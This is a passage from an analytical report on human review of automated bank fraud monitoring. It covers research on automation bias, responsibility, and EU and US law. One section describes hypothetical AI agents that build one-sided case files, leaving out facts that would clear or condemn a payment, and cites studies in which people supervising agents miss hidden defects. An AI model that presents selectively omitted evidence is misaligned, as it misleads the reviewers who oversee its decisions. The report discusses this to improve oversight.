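These participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not simply agreeing with the algorithm. But they changed only 60% of the estimates with the largest errors, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and they changed them by smaller amounts. This is probably because they saw only the short profile the algorithm had used, which didn't show whether a particular pupil had done unexpectedly well or badly. A bank that gives reviewers an override button but no new information could also end up with more trust in the system and slightly worse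 decisions.

### When experienced staff catch bad scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible neglect or abuse. Starting in August 2016, the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20, and the most serious cases carried a label that made investigation mandatory unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. A technical fault gave some cases the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the correct scores and checked whether the workers had followed the wrong ones.

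Workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The results supported their judgment, as the agency went on to provide services in more than half of the underrated cases it investigated, compared with 15% of the others it investigated. Even when a high-risk case showed a score more than 12 points too low, workers were as likely to investigate it as if the score had been right.

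Workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They recognized some of the false alarms, but still investigated 57% of the cases wrongly labeled for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. The need for a supervisor's approval may have contributed.

The workers were paying attention to the score, since the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after its introduction. De-Arteaga and colleagues think they caught errors because they had heard the call, could open the county's records, and had learned the job before the score existed. The fault made some database queries return zeros, but the workers could still see the correct history in the records. The study could not test these explanations separately, and most of the scoring errors were small.

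Other research suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias when doing familiar work, but not immune to it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that found none had experts doing work like their own, and the bias was much weaker in the other studies that did the same. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

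The call workers had information that the faulty score lacked. Zurich's students had no such information, and they did worse than the algorithm alone. The Greek teachers had the evidence they needed, but they saw a mark before forming a view. A bank should therefore consider what the reviewer sees and in what order.

### Scores and explanations tested on fraud analysts

Many monitors show the reviewer an explanation of the score. Two experiments tested such explanations on the same three professional fraud analysts, using real payments from an online merchant. Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the first (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021), and Amarasinghe and colleagues ran the second a year later. The explanations listed the six details that had influenced the score most, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. Both teams compared three common methods of producing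 the list.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first test | Seconds per case, first test | Accuracy, second test | Frauds caught, second test | Seconds per case, second test | Revenue lost to mistakes, second test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment details only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 49% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 49% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 38–41% | 58–67 | 9.7–11.6% |
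| The same with random details as the explanation | not tested | not tested | 83% | 39% | 56 | 9.0% |

In the first test, seeing the score made analysts faster but much less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. But half of the payments in that test were fraudulent, far more than analysts normally see, and analysts could only approve or refuse them. The second test used the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate a case to a senior colleague. The score no longer reduced accuracy. Explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, and a list of random details did about as well as a real explanation.

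Revenue lost is more informative than accuracy when most payments are genuine, and none of the differences in revenue lost was statistically significant. The share of frauds caught fell from 49% to about 40%. This fall was not statistically significant either, but a bank should check for a similar one before adding explanations to a screen. The analysts caught fewer than half of the frauds in every version, so the invented bank's 70% may be optimistic for difficult cases.

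The analysts said they were sure of their decision in 12% of cases with the details alone, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with a real explanation. Their decisions did not improve as their confidence rose, so asking reviewers whether they like an explanation is a bad way to test it.

The score also reduced escalations from 5.9% of cases to 2.2%. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted ten minutes for every escalation. If the times in the table include those minutes, as their discussion suggests, about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating fewer cases, and the analysts barely read faster. A bank that measures only speed could mistake the drop in escalations for an improvement, even though it means fewer calls to customers.

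Both experiments added information in stages, so some of the changes may come from practice. With only three analysts, they also can't show how fraud teams in general respond. But the explanations were obviously weak because they repeated facts already on the screen. They gave the reasons for a high score, when analysts needed to know whether the payment was fraudulent.

Repeating a fact can also lead a reviewer to count it twice. Suppose the odds of fraud are 1 to 9 before anyone considers the customer's phone, and a new phone is five times as common in frauds as in genuine payments. A new phone raises the odds to 5 to 9, a probability of 36%, and the score already includes that increase. A reviewer who reads the score, sees "new phone" in the explanation and adjusts for it again will arrive at odds of 25 to 9, or 74%.

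In interviews, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted details compared with past decisions. They also wanted the screen to show the relevant facts first so they didn't have to read the whole record. Language models can now produce such a summary, but this creates a new risk.

### How language models prepare a case

The fund-tracing agent in *AMLBench*, for example, starts with a few clues, such as a suspicious account, and a period to investigate. The language model chooses a search, reads the transfers it returns and uses them to choose the next search. The model also chooses when to stop searching and submit its findings in the required format.

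The agent in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) helps with customer checks by answering analysts' questions from a database of customers and their connections. It is instructed to cite data, avoid speculation and point out missing information, and the analyst can see which searches it ran. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that draft suspicious activity reports. Separate agents plan the work, identify the type of crime, look for outside information and check the draft against the rules. A human investigator then revises the draft.

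Zhang and colleagues report that analysts using OCBC's live system for finding money mules said its written explanations were less tiring to work with than unaided triage. The explanations also drew their attention to warning signs they would not normally monitor and helped them pick out risky accounts before large sums had moved. This evidence is useful, but it comes from feedback sessions, and the merchant's analysts also thought they had better information even though their decisions were no better.

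If OCBC's analysts decided after reading an explanation of why the customer looked suspicious, its influence could account for part of the 89% confirmation rate. The bank could find out by withholding the explanation for a random half of the alerts and comparing the confirmation rates.

Tests in other fields suggest when such help improves decisions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for court staff who check claims against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. The assistant checked the legal requirements one by one and linked each finding to the documents. With it, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster, depending on the requirement. They made fewer false objections and did not appear to miss more real problems.

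Results were worse when people had to judge an AI agent's work as a whole. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people reviewing an agent's work. When given a long list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy did not noticeably improve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which 36 people supervised an agent that wrote software. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

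The court task had a fixed list of requirements, so a missing document was easy to notice, but a fraud investigation has no such list unless the bank writes one.

### When every fact in the file is true

A reviewer can verify every statement in a case file and still reach the wrong decision, because the file contains only what the machine selected. Suppose the file on the builder's payment reads:

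> The customer has never paid this account before. The payment came from a phone registered two days ago. The amount is four times the customer's average transfer.

All three statements are true, and each links to the right record. But the customer called the bank on Monday to report a broken phone, paid the same builder a deposit from a joint account in March, and makes one or two payments of this size every year. A reviewer would see no sign of these facts in the file. They can use the links to check whether a stated fact was invented, but not to find out what was left out.

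A file that explains a high score is likely to be one-sided even if the model makes no mistakes. If it starts with the details that raised the score most, as OCBC's explanations do, it will usually contain mostly reasons for suspicion. Since most of the invented bank's alerts are false, such files would usually support the wrong conclusion. A file can also be biased toward clearing a payment. An agent that recommends clearing a scam payment because the customer confirmed it in the app may leave out that the customer was on the phone to someone throughout.

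A second AI can check whether the draft follows from the evidence and meets the rules, but if it sees only the evidence the first AI collected, it may miss the same gap. In the restaurant test described earlier, a reviewer who saw only the refund pattern would have had little reason to object when the agent froze every payout.

The file should therefore list the searches the agent ran, including those that found nothing, and the sources it did not check. The software should produce this list from its log, because a language model asked what it left out can report only the omissions it recognises. The bank can also write a short set of questions for each type of alert. For a payment to a new payee, they might include whether the customer had contacted the bank recently and whether anyone in the household had paid the account before. An unanswered question would then be easy to notice, like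 a missing document in the court task.

### Deciding before seeing the score

Another remedy is to ask reviewers for their own judgment first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people who read witness statements and rated a defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI also rated each case, correctly in the first two and incorrectly in the third. Half of the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and half saw it afterwards.

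| | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Own judgment correct when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgment correct in both cases when the AI was right | 35% | 63% |
| Correct after confirming or changing the AI's wrong rating | 43% | 34% |

Judging first protected people from the AI's mistake, but they also lost its help when it was right. Most of the protection disappeared once they saw the wrong rating. The gap between the groups in the final row is small enough to be chance. Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong rating, so many of the others must have moved to "medium". A second experiment, with 260 people and a scale from 0 to 100, confirmed that seeing a wrong rating first shifts people's judgment. When the evidence pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first rated guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who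 saw the AI's rating first.

The bank should therefore save the reviewer's first judgment and not let the reviewer quietly replace it. If that judgment conflicts with the machine's recommendation, the case can go to a second reviewer. If a tenth of the alerts at threshold A led to such conflicts, the second reviews would take 3.6 extra shifts a day. That may be too expensive for ordinary payments but reasonable for account suspensions.

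Even when the score is hidden, reviewers know that every case in the queue scored high enough to become an alert. Mixing in some unflagged payments would make them less sure that any given case had been flagged. It would also give the bank a fairer picture of what reviewers notice for themselves.

### Records, innocent explanations and written reasons

Direct access to the records has the best support from real decisions, which comes from the child-welfare study. It works only if reviewers have time to check the records and know how to interpret them. New staff who always start from a finished file may never learn how, so the bank could have them decide some cases from the records alone, during training and regularly afterwards. The records should come from the original system rather than the monitor's own feed, because otherwise a fault like Allegheny County's would mislead both the reviewer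 and the monitor.

Research only indirectly supports showing reviewers evidence of innocence. The explanations in the fraud experiments already marked reassuring details in green, and they did not help. A separate search that looked only for the most plausible innocent explanation and the records that would confirm it might work better. For the builder's payment, it could find the March deposit. Reviewers would still have to verify what it found, since a scammer can supply a convincing invoice.

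De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions, which is a reason to ask reviewers for written explanations. But this can backfire if the bank requires explanations only from reviewers who disagree with the machine. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the extra typing required to reject a value made people reject fewer of them, and a mandatory explanation for every override would probably have a similar effect. Agreeing and disagreeing should take the same effort, and the screen should have no preselected decision.

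Writing a reason for every alert, at half a minute each, would take three shifts a day at threshold A. The bank could require reasons only for refusals, suspensions and large payments, as long as the rule depended on the type of case and applied whichever way the reviewer decided. Each reason should name at least one record the reviewer opened that was not in the machine's file, because a reason that could be copied from the file or written by a language model doesn't show that the reviewer examined the case.

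## Assigning responsibility and meeting the law

Suppose a reviewer at the invented bank clears a €1,000 payment, and it turns out that a thief sent it. The reviewer made the final decision, but other people chose the threshold, the size of the team and the information on the screen. A policy that only names the reviewer as the decision-maker leaves open who is responsible for those choices.

### Three kinds of responsibility

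| Responsibility | Who has it at the invented bank | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding a case | The reviewer | Whether to refuse, release or escalate one payment |
| Designing and staffing the monitoring | The head of fraud operations and the executive who sets the budget | The detector, the threshold, the number of reviewers, the time per alert and the rule for expired alerts |
| Answering for the institution | The bank as a company, through its board | Refunds, and the bank's answers to customers, regulators and courts |

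With threshold A and 18 reviewers who take alerts in order of arrival, 144 of the day's 200 frauds succeed. The monitor misses 40 of these, alerts for another 80 expire before anyone looks at them, and reviewers wrongly clear the other 24. Even if reviewers made no mistakes, 120 frauds a day would still succeed, so training or disciplining reviewers can't solve most of the problem. The bank has to answer to customers and regulators for all 144, though local law determines which ones it must refund.

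In a shift of 60 alerts, a reviewer sees four or five frauds and mistakenly clears slightly more than one of them on average, so a single missed fraud is not a sign of carelessness. A manager can reasonably ask whether the reviewer opened the relevant records and whether they have a higher error rate than colleagues with similar cases.

### The penalty on U.S. Bank's risk officer

In 2020 FinCEN imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent the bank's violations involving the alert caps described earlier. It did not accuse him of clearing suspicious customers himself.

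The case depended heavily on what LaFontaine was in a position to know. Two subordinates told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and staff sent him memos about the shortage of investigators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had warned U.S. Bank several times that it risked enforcement action if it limited monitoring to fit its staffing. FinCEN had also publicly penalised other banks for the same practice.

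The penalty was tiny compared with the $185 million FinCEN imposed on the bank, and would have paid for only two or three compliance employees for a year. But it fell on an individual rather than on the bank, which had received the savings from understaffing, so even a modest penalty could influence how an executive responds to the next warning.

ACFCS, an association of financial crime specialists, called the penalty rare and reported that some people thought it could be illegal, because technically only anti-money-laundering officers and the board are accountable for gaps in a bank's programme. If they are right, an executive who controls the budget could overrule the anti-money-laundering officer without being liable for the result. The objection has some force, since people should know in advance what they will have to answer for. A bank can address this by writing down who may change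 the threshold, who may hire reviewers, and who must respond when either of them reports a problem.

### Blaming the person nearest the failure

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on a person who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

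Her argument begins with automation taking over most of the work of controlling a system, while a person remains nearby to supervise or step in during an emergency. When something goes wrong, investigators and the public look for a human decision, and the operator's is the easiest to find. They pay less attention to the earlier decisions of designers and managers, which limited what the operator could see and do.

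One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had signaled a valve to close, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. The operators made mistakes, but the panel had made them likely. A fraud reviewer who clears a payment because the screen omits the customer's call to the bank is in a similar position.

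Elish's argument relies on a few well-known accidents, so it can't show how often people are unfairly blamed. Some operators have real control and use it badly. The Citigroup trader, for example, could have read the other fields before overriding the warnings, but British regulators also fined the firm about £62 million in total for its weak controls. Removing all personal responsibility could make reviewers less careful, since people tend to check a machine's advice more when they have to answer for their decisions.

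Blame should depend on how much control a person had. If the invented bank disciplined reviewers for every missed fraud, they could protect themselves by refusing more of the payments they doubted, including legitimate ones from genuine customers. It would be fairer to discipline a reviewer who never opened the records, provided the bank had allowed enough time to do so.

### When human review is only symbolic

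How much control the human reviewer had also matters under European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the affected person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the affected person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The GDPR's introductory text lists fraud monitoring as a purpose for which the law may authorise automated decisions.

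A company might try to avoid these restrictions by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends. The European guidelines address this by requiring meaningful intervention by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Dutch rulings against Uber.

Uber's case tested this rule on fraud monitoring. The company had permanently closed the accounts of four drivers it accused of fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the appeal, software first applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two employees on Uber's risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

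In March 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted this as human intervention. WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *March 2021*, says the two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. But the court ordered Uber to show two of the drivers the personal data behind its decision, because Uber had not told them what it accused them of doing.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the finding on human intervention for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted these drivers or let them respond. The court found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases where the risk team spoke to a suspended driver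 before deciding whether to close the account.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible. Uber lost against the other drivers because it could not show that its employees had affected the result. The ruling does not require every reviewer to phone the customer, and it does not rule out relying on two reviewers. But a bank whose reviewers spend six minutes on an alert, speak to nobody and record only "refused" could also have difficulty showing that they affected the result.

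The court also held that the GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. A customer could therefore lose that right because a person took part, even if the software's score mattered most. Metikoš criticises this reading and prefers the broader approach of the Austrian regulator, which granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

Uber had to give the three successful drivers a general explanation of the factors it had considered and their relative weight. Uber argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court did not let it withhold the explanation entirely. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports the same conclusion. A bank can probably keep its exact threshold secret and still tell a customer which kinds of information led to a refusal.

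Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 a court found that it owed €584,000 in penalty payments in the cases of two drivers, with another €4,000 due for each further day it failed to comply. The drivers' union ADCU said in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had supplied more information about the human review but nothing meaningful about the automated part.

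In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice also extended Article 22, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A company that sells fraud scores to banks could face the same argument if the banks nearly always refuse customers with high scores. If that argument succeeded, the supplier would be responsible for the decision under Article 22, even if a bank employee confirmed each refusal.

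### Uber's €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over other account closures and suspensions between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled the case, which began with complaints from 171 French drivers, because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software temporarily suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

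In the 2023 ruling, Uber had reviewers but could not show that they had a real influence on its decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that in this case, the authority found no human involvement in the decisions it penalised. The authority treated even temporary suspensions as significant because drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

Uber disputes both the findings and the size of the fine. According to Sterling's Reuters article, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently close those accounts without human review. It also denied automating permanent removals, which contradicts the authority's finding about drivers with low ratings. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators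 over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said it had discontinued the policies years ago.

Uber also argued that the fine was disproportionate because few drivers were affected, saying it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the five calendar years and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it is little help in estimating the total. The short length of the suspensions is a better argument, because the GDPR does not specify how long someone must lose access to income before the effect counts as significant.

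Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had made a final decision. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates that the fine is about 46% of the legal maximum, which is 4% of worldwide annual turnover. It also cites an analysis finding that nearly 40% of the value of announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge. Uber may therefore end up paying much less.

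If the courts uphold the Dutch authority's reasoning, an automatic suspension of a bank account could need a legal exception even when a person reviews it the next day. A customer who can't access their wages is in a similar position to a driver who can't work. A half-hour hold on one €1,000 payment is less likely to count as significant, although it could if the payment were a deposit on a home. The invented bank should record which legal exception it relies on for each automatic action and make it easy for customers to reach a person.

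The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the proposal would let a company decide by software alone even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal had not become law when the Dutch authority issued the fine.

### The AI Act and its fraud exception

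The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a system for its own use is also a provider under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law. A bank that builds its own high-risk system therefore has both sets of duties.

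Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Under Article 26, the deployer must give this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An override button would not meet that standard if reviewers were untrained or if managers punished them for using it.

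Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise this division of duties in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The provider must make awareness of automation bias possible, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where the provider doesn't control workloads or incentives. They also doubt that regulators could easily prove bias, since many decisions have no certain correct answer. Fraud is partly an exception, because victims later report some of the payments that reviewers wrongly cleared. Another weakness of the wording is that awareness may not help much. In the experiment on Greek teachers, for example, those who distrusted the AI still stayed close to its harsh marks.

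Most payment-fraud monitors will not have these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". This exception applies only to the entry on creditworthiness, so a system that detects fraud can still be high-risk if it falls under another entry.

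| What the AI system does | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scores customers' payments for fraud | Generally not |
| Estimates whether a loan applicant will repay | Yes |
| Checks a loan application for a false identity | Generally not |
| Monitors and evaluates the behaviour of employees, including for fraud | Probably, under the entry on employment |
| Helps a public agency decide whether to stop or reclaim essential benefits | Probably, under the entry on public assistance |

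A system's purpose can also change. If the invented bank started using its fraud score to set customers' credit limits, the score would help to assess creditworthiness, and the bank could no longer rely on the exception for that use.

An amendment of 8 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for the high-risk uses in the table from August 2026 to December 2027. Banks and public agencies have more time to redesign their systems, but Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018 and still does. The AI Act leaves the GDPR unchanged, so a fraud monitor outside the high-risk category can still make an unlawful automated decision. The GDPR also covers simple fixed rules, while the AI Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their output.

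### Automated decisions about money laundering

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation 2024/1624, has its own provision on automated decisions. It applies from July 2027. Article 76(5) allows banks to use automated processes and AI, but only with the data they collect under the regulation's rules on checking customers. Meaningful human intervention is compulsory for decisions to:

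- start, refuse or continue a business relationship
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one outside a continuing relationship
- increase or reduce the checks on a customer

The customer may ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, unless the decision concerns a report of suspicion to the authorities. This right applies even when a person took part in the decision, so it partly fills the gap that Metikoš identified in the Dutch court's reading of the GDPR.

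The list includes closing an account but not refusing one ordinary payment by an existing customer. A temporary suspension falls between the two, and its treatment may depend on how long it lasts and what the customer can still do. A long automatic suspension could amount to closing the account without the required human decision.

The rule about changing the level of checks may create more work than banks expect. Suppose software at the invented bank moves 1,000 customers a month into a category with stricter checks. Reviewing each customer for six minutes would take about 17 shifts a month. The bank could manage that, but six minutes may not be enough to examine a customer's whole history, and simply approving the software's list would be hard to defend as meaningful intervention.

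### Model risk guidance in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22 for banks. Its main banking regulators instead publish guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is the Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2. It replaces the general guidance of 2011, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering, SR 21-8.

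The guidance mainly concerns the design of monitoring, not the decisions in individual cases. It recommends comparing a model's output with what actually happened and checking whether several models depend on the same data or assumptions. It also recommends "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get the model changed. Effective challenge gives someone the power to get a faulty rule corrected, which a reviewer may lack even if they are free to overrule the monitor on one payment.

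These recommendations also apply to software from suppliers, even when the supplier keeps the code secret. The bank should still find out how the product works and test whether it stays accurate. The bank therefore remains responsible for a monitor it buys.

But SR 26-2 does not create enforceable standards. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of the law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that repeated U.S. Bank's alert caps could not defend itself by pointing out that the guidance is voluntary, because FinCEN based its penalties on the Bank Secrecy Act.

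The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as new and rapidly changing. Simple fixed rules are outside its scope too. At a bank that combines all of these, the coverage is uneven:

| Part of the monitoring | Covered by SR 26-2? |
|---|---|
| A rule that flags any payment over €5,000 to a new payee | No |
| A learned fraud score | Yes |
| A language model that summarises the alert | No |
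| An AI agent that investigates the alert and recommends a decision | No |

The exclusion leaves banks without specific guidance on the tools most likely to shape a reviewer's opinion, though it is understandable because detailed rules for AI agents could go out of date quickly. The regulators say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for these tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies planned to seek public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

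A bank can already compare an agent's recommendations with later outcomes and give an independent person the power to withdraw the agent.

### Alerts as evidence of what the bank knew

Gilfix and Gicqueau warn in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that recorded alerts and review decisions may affect lawsuits over the financial abuse of older people. These records could become evidence of what a bank knew before it released a suspicious payment.

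Such a case can depend on what the bank knew. In 2010, for example, a California appeal court held that a bank providing ordinary services could be liable for assisting financial abuse only if it knew about the wrongdoing. A customer has better evidence that the bank knew if they can show that the monitor flagged the payment and a reviewer read the alert, rather than only that the payment was unusual.

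An alert does not prove that the bank knew about a fraud, because most alerts concern genuine payments. An expired alert is even weaker evidence, because employees may never have seen it, although the customer could argue that the bank was negligent in leaving it unread. Courts will have to decide how strongly a warning processed only by software counts as evidence of what the bank knew.

There could be many such records. With threshold A and 18 reviewers, the invented bank releases 104 flagged frauds a day, or about 38,000 a year. Even a full team of reviewers would clear about 17,500 flagged frauds a year.

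This gives banks a reason to raise the threshold or keep fewer records, but both could make things worse. A higher threshold leaves more fraud unflagged, and U.S. Bank's caps did not protect it from penalties. FinCEN used internal warnings as evidence in both its cases. A court can also penalize a bank for deleting records if the bank should have expected a lawsuit.

In the United States, a bank is not allowed to reveal whether it filed a suspicious activity report, but courts generally allow access to ordinary business records about the underlying payments. The two sides in a dispute may therefore disagree about whether an alert is an ordinary record or would reveal that a report exists. Before any dispute begins, a bank should get legal advice on how to separate these records.

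Good records can also help the bank. Suppose a reviewer phones a customer about a €5,000 transfer, explains why it looks like a scam, and releases it after the customer insists it is genuine. A note of the call would show that the bank took the warning seriously. The record should also include the estimated probability of fraud at the time, because a file marked only "suspicious" could suggest that the bank knew more than it did. If an alert expired, the file should show how long it waited and how many reviewers were on duty, so that a later investigation doesn't blame a reviewer who had no chance to read it.

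## Testing whether the person's authority is real

European law expects a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change a decision, and a bank may have to prove in court that its reviewers have both. The bank can check this before any court case. Reviewers have real authority when they can change the outcome, can see the evidence, have enough time, know the work, and are not penalized for disagreeing with the monitor.

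In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a similar list of what a person needs to oversee a system effectively: causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

| Condition | Nearest condition in Sterz and colleagues | Sign of failure |
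|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Causal power | The payment goes through or stays blocked whatever the reviewer decides |
| Access to the evidence | Epistemic access | Reviewers open no records beyond the monitor's file |
| Enough time | Part of causal power and epistemic access | Decisions take seconds, or alerts expire unread |
| Competence | None, because the other conditions cover it | Reviewers misjudge test cases even with the records and plenty of time |
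| No penalty for disagreeing | Partly fitting intentions | Disagreeing needs a form or a manager's approval, and agreeing does not |

Sterz and colleagues leave out competence because being competent means knowing what to do and being able to do it. An auditor should still test it separately, since training can help an incompetent reviewer but not one whose screen doesn't show the evidence. Self-control has no separate row in the table. A reviewer who is too tired or bored to concentrate lacks it, and the sign is that their accuracy falls during the shift.

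The last row covers more than the reviewer's intentions, because even a well-meaning reviewer may let a wrong flag stand to avoid justifying overruling it. Sterz and colleagues therefore list accountability as both a help and a hindrance.

They also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores what the reviewer decides. They argue that someone without causal power, epistemic access or self-control is not morally responsible for the result either. People seem to sense this, as *Don't blame me* (2026) found in an experiment on overseeing a drone. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less informed and less connected to a crash than those who had one.

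### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million system that compared benefit claims with employers' records. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a pretrial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 or 14 days, the system recorded intentional fraud. It did the same for some answers, even when the claimant denied any intent. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, which it collected from tax refunds and wages.

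The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", because it followed fixed rules that the agency had written. It could not work out what a claimant had intended.

Employees could decide a case themselves, but they applied the same rules as the automated system, under which an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud. A decision under an employee's name might therefore have involved no more judgment than an automatic one. In one claimant's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the decisions, but the file labeled changes made seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. as "batch", which meant an automatic step.

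A consulting firm had recommended a safer design in which MiDAS would only suggest decisions to an examiner, but an examiner who disagreed would still have needed a manager's approval. The firm also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh.

More senior people also had little effect. A lawyer who led the agency's policy group recommended against the fraud rules, but the advice "went unheeded", according to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop collection. The agency also laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

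Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed the unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The results are in the Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

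Investigators may have prevented some mistakes, or the agency may have sent them the stronger cases. Either way, nearly half of the fraud findings that a person handled were wrong.

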